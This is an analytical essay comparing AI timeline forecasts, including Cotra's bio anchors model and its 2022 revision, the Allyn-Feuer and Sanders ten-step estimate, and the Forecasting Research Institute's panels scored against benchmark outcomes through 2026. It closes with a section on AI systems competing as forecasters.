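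### Comparing a machine with a brain

Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020 and warned that many of its inputs were not well established. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she explained that AI would count as transformative if it made economic growth ten times faster, enough to double the economy every two and a half years. The report estimates when a developer could afford the computation needed to train a model with that kind of effect.

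She first asked how many arithmetic operations the training would take using the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained such a model, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. There are several ways to answer, which she called biological anchors. The table follows the summary in *Grokking Bioanchors* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

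| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
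| Long-horizon network | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | | 10% |

The "horizon" is roughly how much data a model must process before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A true-or-false question has a short horizon, while a skill like running a company could have a very long one. The table gives each horizon as the time a person would need to take in the same amount of data. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the forecasting model.

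Some of the anchors required speculative assumptions. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. The lifetime calculation originally gave 10²⁷. She raised it because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because the original figure implied a substantial chance that the AI systems of the time were already close to transformative. Even after that increase, the highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest.

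### From operations to a date

Suppose that training takes C operations with 2020 methods. Let S(t) be the amount that a developer will spend on one training run in year t, H(t) the number of operations that a dollar buys, and A(t) the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the work since 2020. The developer can afford the model once

S(t) × H(t) × A(t) ≥ C.

Cotra assumed that H would double about every two and a half years until it had grown a millionfold, and that A would double every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. She expected spending to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

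By her estimate, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so training the medium-horizon network would have cost $300 quadrillion, far more than all the money in the world. By 2050, H and A would each have doubled twelve times if neither had reached its limit. Together, these doublings would make training 17 million times cheaper, reducing the cost to about $18 billion.

Repeating this for every anchor and taking a weighted average of the results gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because regulation and other bottlenecks could cause delays, and too low for late ones, because researchers would probably have found other ways to build it by then.

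In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, her colleague Holden Karnofsky called the method the best available for a "best guess estimate", but admitted that it had much less history behind it than climate modelling.

### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

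Cotra's most important reason was a lower bar for what would count as transformative AI. She had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough. If AI developers need ten more years to build an artificial scientist, AI systems that make them ten times as fast would cut that to one year. She also came to think that the first such systems would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made the short-horizon anchor more plausible. She gave significant weight to the idea that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain might be enough.

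Other changes were smaller. She had underestimated how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. She had treated progress as a fixed trend, although profitable AI products would attract investment and AI systems might speed up research. AI had also beaten forecasters' expectations on several tests, and deep learning had kept improving with scale, an outcome to which she had given an 80% probability.

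One of her reasons for caution soon became outdated. In August 2022 she thought the lack of vigorous commercial use of language models suggested that they might be less impressive than they seemed, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

She said the new numbers were rough. They gave about a 10% chance by 2026, only 5% more for the four years to 2030, and another 20% for the six years after that. A reader called this pattern "really weird" and suggested moving the 10% to 2027 or 2028. If 2026 ends without transformative AI, readers will learn almost nothing from that 10% about whether her model is good, and they can learn more by examining its inputs.

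### Checking spending and algorithms

Scott Alexander reviewed the inputs in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He took his figures from a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which took them from Epoch AI. They include "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

| Yearly growth | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's figure |
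|---|---|---|
| Spending, and operations per dollar | | Close to her assumptions |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra had forecast spending well, though critics might have expected it to be the hardest part to predict. But the comparison mostly covers 2020 to 2025, when she expected spending to surge, so we can't yet judge whether she was right about the slower growth she expected afterwards.

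She greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. In the medium-horizon example, threefold yearly progress alone would bring the cost down to $18 billion in 2032 instead of 2050. Compounded over six years, the difference between 3.6 and 10.7 in the bottom row amounts to a factor of nearly 700.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. She reduced this to 1.3 because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow test than they would on the many abilities of a transformative model. Measured in doublings, her adjustment accounts for less than a third of the error, and the rest comes from the study. According to Astral Codex Ten,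 later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, and tasks at the frontier.

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that she had based this part of the forecast on one paper about image classifiers. A reader of the 2022 update told her that newer data suggested a doubling every year. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that she had made the model overconfident by using single values for uncertain quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. His criticism has held up best, since the model gave less than a 10% chance to the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

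Astral Codex Ten also reports that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI. Like Cotra's model, Davidson's measures progress in effective compute, which counts improvements in software as well as computing power. Open Philanthropy gives the hypothetical example of one operation with 2025 software doing the work of ten with 2020 software. If software efficiency tripled every year, one operation would do the work of about 240. Davidson's model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, and it originally gave a date of about 2040 for full automation of the economy.

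But in Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), the growth figures alone only move full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change, to 2030, comes from a separate estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, that estimate lowers the effective operations needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³². Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. His final forecast has a mean of 2030, a conservative scenario of 2035 and an aggressive one of 2026. People still do most of the world's work, so the aggressive scenario is about to fail.

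A more basic assumption, that enough computation will produce transformative AI at all, remains largely untested. If effective compute started at GPT-3's 10²³ in 2020 and grew 10.7 times a year, it passed the lifetime anchor in 2025. Transformative AI did not follow, which counts against that anchor, though Cotra had given it a weight of only 5%. At the same rate, effective compute would reach the short-horizon anchor in 2029. Astral Codex Ten considers that anchor already ruled out, because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. This seems premature, because the anchor is a claim about how much computation training will take, and by this estimate nobody has used nearly that much.

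Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to compare influential compute-based models with outcomes as evidence comes in. The two reviews are a start, but both depend on Epoch AI's estimates, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders worked at OpenAI, had a doctorate in applied physics, and had won prizes in forecasting competitions.

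The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The two men took this to mean that such systems must be in large-scale use by 2043, at a cost of no more than $25 an hour, including any robot bodies. A superhuman system that cost too much to replace ordinary workers would not qualify.

They then listed ten steps that all have to happen. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and the third column gives the running product.

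| Step | Probability | Product so far | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% | Open |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | Open |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | Partly checkable |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% | Open |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | Partly checkable |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | Not derailed so far |
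| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% | Not derailed so far |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% | Not derailed so far |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% | Not derailed so far |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% | Not derailed so far |

The first five steps alone bring the chance down to 1.1%, so they matter more than the last five, though the last five look alarming. The lowest probability is for running costs. The two men estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expected hardware to improve by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years.

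### The objection to long chains

A forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If ten steps each have a 79% chance, the chance of all ten happening is about 10%, and the steps would have to average about 93% to give an even chance overall. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they name two ways it could be unfair.

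One mistake is to multiply the steps' separate probabilities when the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and that each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and 30% if it is hard. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the five together gives 7.8%. But success at the first step is evidence that AI is easy, so the chance of the second rises to 75%, and with each further success the chances of the later steps rise to 84%, 88% and 89%. Multiplying the first step's 60% by these four figures gives the correct answer, 30%, which is nearly four times the naive one.

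The multiplication is sound as long as each probability takes the earlier successes into account. The authors reply that theirs do. For instance, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than we do today. They add that early success can also make later steps less likely, because governments that see AGI coming are more likely to regulate it or go to war over it. This is a fair reply, but nobody can verify how completely they imagined a world in which the first two steps had succeeded. That world would have machines able to learn any job, and some of them could design chips and robots.

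The other possible unfairness is to treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it. They say they chose generic steps to avoid this, and that their only strong claim about the technology is that AGI will run on transistors made in expensive factories. Yet their essay also compares invention to crossing a foggy forest, where travellers need only one clear path. Cotra's 2022 update describes a possible way around the learning step, in which AI systems that learn inefficiently speed up AI research until somebody invents better ones. If there were a 50% chance of getting around that step when it failed, its probability would rise from 40% to 70%, and the final estimate from 0.4% to 0.7%.

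### What has happened to the steps

Nobody can yet say whether the algorithms step has succeeded, because the only conclusive evidence would be a transformative AGI. The essay supports its 60% estimate with tasks that had proved harder than expected, including walking, reading medical scans and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. Its best evidence is a list of 31 predictions about self-driving cars, made between 1940 and 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mark 27 as overoptimistic and the other four as unknown. Three of those four have since come due, but whether they were right depends on what the forecasters meant. The authors assume they meant widespread use or cars on sale, and note that pilot taxi services might count under a looser reading.

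The hardware estimate can be checked against recent progress. An improvement of 100 times in 15 years is 36% a year. *Takeoff speeds update* puts the recent rate at 35% to 60% a year, which would mean an improvement of 90 to 1,150 times over 15 years. The two authors' ceiling of 100 times is therefore close to the bottom of the recent range, though progress could slow as chips approach physical limits.

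Some evidence about running costs comes from METR's 2024 tests, in which AI systems matched researchers who had about four hours for an engineering problem, at roughly a tenth of the cost. People did much better than AI when both had more time. The tests show that AI can be cheap for tasks it can do, but they don't show what a system able to do everything would cost. Even if the cost step were certain to succeed, the final probability would rise only to 2.5%.

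None of the five kinds of derailment has stopped AI so far. If those risks were spread evenly over the period to 2043, having avoided them until late 2026 would raise the total from 0.40% to just under 0.5%. The authors expect most of the danger from war and regulation to come when AGI is near, so the rise may be even smaller.

### Why the two answers are so far apart

Cotra's 2020 figures imply a chance of about 30% by 2043, and her 2022 figures a little over 50%. Much of the gap between these and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% arises because the forecasts describe different events. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a transformative model, and later decided that automating AI research would be enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked when cheap machines, including robots, would be doing nearly all work. They gave their first two steps, which are closest to Cotra's question, a joint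 probability of 24%. They also thought transformative AGI was rather likely to exist by 2100.

The two models also combine their parts differently. Cotra averaged several alternatives, so an anchor that put transformative AI beyond reach could remove only its own share of the probability. The other model multiplies its estimates, so a single pessimistic one lowers the whole result. Cotra also left out wars, regulation and other outside events that might halt research. One reader of her 2022 update warned that if regulation delayed AI by twenty years, every forecast that had assumed no interference would look bad in hindsight.

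The two forecasts reflect a disagreement about whether AI will help to build better AI. Cotra came to expect this, which would make several of the ten steps easier at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were pessimistic that AI would rapidly accelerate progress in hardware. They also thought the brain did far more computation than some of Cotra's readers assumed. One commenter on her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* put the brain at 10¹⁴ operations a second, a million times less than the lower end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range.

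On present evidence, the 2020 model's rate of algorithmic progress is no longer defensible, and neither is the median of 2050 that depends on it. The forecast should also be much less certain, because changing one poorly researched number moved it by well over a decade. The general approach can still be defended, since computation and spending have grown much as Cotra expected.

Hardware has been improving at least as fast as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought possible, and AI's recent results in mathematics and programming make their 60% for the algorithms look low. But their conclusion is harder to overturn than Cotra's. Raising the first three steps to 90%, 70% and 60% and keeping the rest would still give only 3.9%. Getting just above 10% would also require raising robots to 90% and chip production to 80%, and the evidence for those two increases is much weaker.

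If transformative AGI by their definition exists in 2043, the two men will score worse than someone who gave it a 30% chance, with a log score of −5.5 against −1.2. If it doesn't, they will score better, with almost zero against −0.36.

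## Forecasting panels and short-term milestones

Nobody can check Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% estimate until 2043. Forecasters who want a track record sooner must answer questions that can be settled within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such answers since 2022, when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as superforecasters, who had a record of accuracy over short periods, and experts on risks including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

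In an ordinary forecasting tournament, people soon learn how well they did. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this format works poorly for extreme risks, because feedback comes slowly and short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters worked through four stages in four months. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century.

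### What the 2022 forecasters missed

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute graded the forecasts. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is the multiple-choice exam that Metaculus uses in its harder AGI question, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages.

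| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters had a log score of −3.8 and the experts had −2.5. Both scores are poor, but the experts gave the actual outcome almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

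Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So general skepticism about new technology can't explain why they underestimated AI.

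Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

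The forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives this as one reason to discount the superforecasters' views on AGI. The commenter adds that their forecasts of computing power were very wrong and that superforecasters are selected for skill at near-term politics. The timing explains some of the error, but it is a weak excuse because the forecasters were supposed to allow for products that did not exist yet.

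The next group of questions will be resolved in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Unlike most AGI forecasts, this one specifies who will decide whether AGI has arrived, but the answer will depend on one man's opinion.

### A standing panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. When a question asks for a quantity, each member gives a median and the lower and upper quartiles. About half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts,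 and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel gave dates for AGI in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
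- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

(A footnote to the same post describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance", which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.)

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

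The experts' often-quoted median date for AGI, 2050, leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century that AGI has arrived. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because the medians come from separate questions, but it is a better estimate of when the experts think AGI becomes more likely than not.

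Letting the panel decide makes the forecast gradable without an examination or a model car, but the result then depends on who is on the panel and how strictly they read the definition. An earlier LEAP question shows how easily such results can be misreported. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out, the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best match in 2030. An expert could predict that 23% of her colleagues would choose it while being nearly certain that it would not happen.

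In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario and keeping separate questions that the institute could score. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this particular problem because it asks for the probability of a majority.

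### Forecasts and outcomes

FrontierMath contains math problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) contains difficult programming problems. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The table gives median forecasts, with a quartile or another indication of spread in brackets where the institute published one.

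| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75% (23% of them said 90% or more), public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | Experts 33% (a quarter of superforecasters said 60% or more) | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
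| Year the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2037 | Open |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
| The same, 2030 | Experts 18% (lower quartile 9%) | Open |

The final FrontierMath score, the revenue row and the figures for work in 2025 come from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and scored its forecasts and his own in October 2026. The institute's pages support his conclusion that the panel expected AI capabilities to improve more slowly than they did, but differ from his account on some details.

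Todd gives 53% as the best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after the survey closed on 20 December. According to a comment under that post, the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd's figure would correspond to eight. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so small differences in the test or the model could produce the gap. On either figure, AI had matched the experts' forecast for 2030 almost as soon as they made it.

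He also says that in April AI reached the three-hour horizon that most people expected for the end of 2026. The institute dates this to 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart. The result, 3 hours and 6 minutes, passed the public's median forecast but was slightly below the medians of the experts and superforecasters, whose forecasts could still prove accurate. Those two groups had expected the horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 in eight months, and most of that rise came within three weeks.

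The longer forecast looks harder to defend. The horizon has to grow 2.6-fold to go from 3.1 hours to eight. If it doubled only once a year, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts' median of 2030 would be about right only if each doubling took roughly three years.

The panel's forecast for AI-assisted work was too low partly because the survey gave respondents a low baseline. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, they saw a figure of 2% of American work hours, taken from an early version of an economics paper. The revised paper gave a range whose midpoint was 4.1%, already above the 4% that Todd says most people expected for the end of 2025. No similar data problem explains the panel's miss on FrontierMath.

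Todd scores his own forecasts fairly frankly. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 40% a year before that. He also forecast 97% for 2030 and counts the 94% reached in September 2026 as more than three years early, although it is still three points short. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. By his count, three of his five formal forecasts fell within his intervals, and the other two were much too slow.

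If these intervals run between the quartiles that LEAP collects, a well-calibrated forecaster should expect about three out of five, since half of all results should fall outside. Two misses would be more worrying with 90% intervals. Some of the three haven't resolved yet, so his record could still get better or worse.

### What they got right

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says this was correct. He wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". People who believed company leaders' claims about imminent AGI could easily have predicted something more dramatic.

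Whether AI has had a large effect on GDP, however, depends on which effect is meant. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom produced roughly half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came from companies buying equipment and software, so a forecast about productivity gains in other industries could still be right. The paper also cites studies that found small effects on total employment, but one found significant declines in entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI.

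It was also a fairly easy forecast. Someone who thought AI was useless and someone who thought it would transform the economy in 2032 would both have made it. Simply predicting no change had already beaten most individuals in the 2022 tournament.

Another group predicted benchmark scores well. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most worked in or had studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were much less representative of AI researchers than LEAP's experts are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

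| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advance as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

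The respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified. Yet even this group expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8 times.

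### How many mistakes is it?

If a forecaster's medians are too low on all of ten unrelated questions, she is either badly calibrated or very unlucky, because a well-calibrated forecaster would have about a one in a thousand chance of this result. But AI benchmark scores are related, since a better model usually improves in mathematics, programming and reading together, so one unexpected improvement can make all ten medians too low.

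If the four results in the table had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities in the 2022 tournament would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' would imply 1 in 500. If instead an olympiad gold guaranteed the three benchmark scores, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold, which was 1 in 43 for superforecasters and 1 in 12 for experts. Events that a well-calibrated expert gives a 1 in 12 chance will happen fairly often.

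Todd describes how reasonable forecasts can all miss in the same direction. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. If the two trends were equally likely, a forecaster who did this on ten benchmarks would be too low on all ten half the time and too high on all ten the other half, yet still be well calibrated.

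According to Astral Codex Ten, some forecasting experts see the whole record as a single correlated failure, in which people underestimated AI between 2022 and 2026, and expect progress to return towards the historical average. Others think the usual forecasting method is at fault. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the case at hand. In AI, people who reasoned from one big idea, such as that models improve predictably with more computation, may have done better.

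It is more useful to count the occasions on which the forecasters underestimated AI than to count the questions. They underestimated it in 2022, before ChatGPT. LEAP's experts did so again in 2025, with three more years of evidence, on FrontierMath in an early survey and on programming in November and December. This looks more like a consistent tendency than bad luck on one occasion, though two or three occasions are few. The AI Digest results also show that people could have used public information to forecast the 2025 benchmarks more accurately.

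The habit may partly come from an arithmetical mistake. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that, on the curve AI was following, a rise from 2% to 4% was equivalent to one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects another two-point gain, from 10% to 12%, will guess too low and repeat the error on every test. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

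### Should AGI dates move too?

Forecasters who underestimated benchmark progress should move their AGI dates earlier only if fast progress is more likely when AGI is coming soon than when it isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. She thinks rapid benchmark progress is 80% likely if AGI is coming by then and 40% likely if it isn't. After seeing rapid progress, she should raise her estimate to 46%. If she had thought rapid progress was 70% likely even without AGI by 2040, she should raise it only to 33%.

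Forecasters disagree about which case is closer to the truth. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about what can be inferred about AGI from benchmark scores. Tests such as RE-Bench have clear goals and quick feedback, which real research often lacks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

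The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust. But in the 2022 tournament, it found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the most accurate forecasters had no distinctive view for others to adopt.

Mathematics offers some evidence that the scores do carry over. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of doing so in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI claimed a solution that September. If mathematicians confirm it, the gap was much smaller than Todd expected, and the AI researchers surveyed in December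 2024 were even further off. Revenue is further evidence, since customers pay for useful work, not test scores.

LEAP's members have somewhat raised their estimates of AI's impact. In the 2026 survey, they again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The institute found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

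Superforecasters' AGI dates also seem to have moved earlier since 2022. Those in the earlier tournament gave AGI a 21% chance by 2050, according to the forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of*, whereas LEAP's figures imply about 40% by 2047. The comparison is loose because the definitions and many of the people differ.

Forecasters who chose a late date because they expected slow progress in mathematics and programming should move it earlier. Those who expect robotics to be the obstacle have less reason to, but LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, so that argument doesn't apply to it. The missed forecasts are therefore stronger evidence against the panel's 2050 date than against a similar date for HLMI.

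### When the forecaster is an AI system

AI systems have themselves become good at forecasting. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test with 1,000 regularly updated questions about future events, so no model could have read the answers. At the time, expert human forecasters beat the best language model. LEAP later asked its members when AI would overtake superforecasters on the test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public.

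In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the test. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the best of them, built by the company Cassi AI. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The result is compatible with equal skill but doesn't prove it.

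The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, although superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute's own description supports much of the criticism.

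About half of a system's score comes from questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, where it can see the current price. Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 entrants and found that none had beaten the price after he corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Neither has therefore been shown to forecast better than the market on these questions.

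Metaculus compared bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions in early 2026. The professionals won by 1.25 points on its scoring scale, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 95% interval for the 2026 result ran from a 2.37-point loss to a 4.87-point win. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Bots then came first, second and fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup, which ended in September. Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so this was another AI result that forecasters had thought unlikely. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. But Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with one of the forecasting start-ups,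 compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

All of this evidence covers short periods. The Cup's questions resolve within four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the nearest deadlines. Even the best human forecasters are less accurate further ahead. A 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Nobody has yet measured how quickly accuracy declines for AI systems, because they have not been competent forecasters for long enough.

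Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040, and they answered 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring for anyone who wants to replace a human forecaster with a cheaper AI, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know before 2040.

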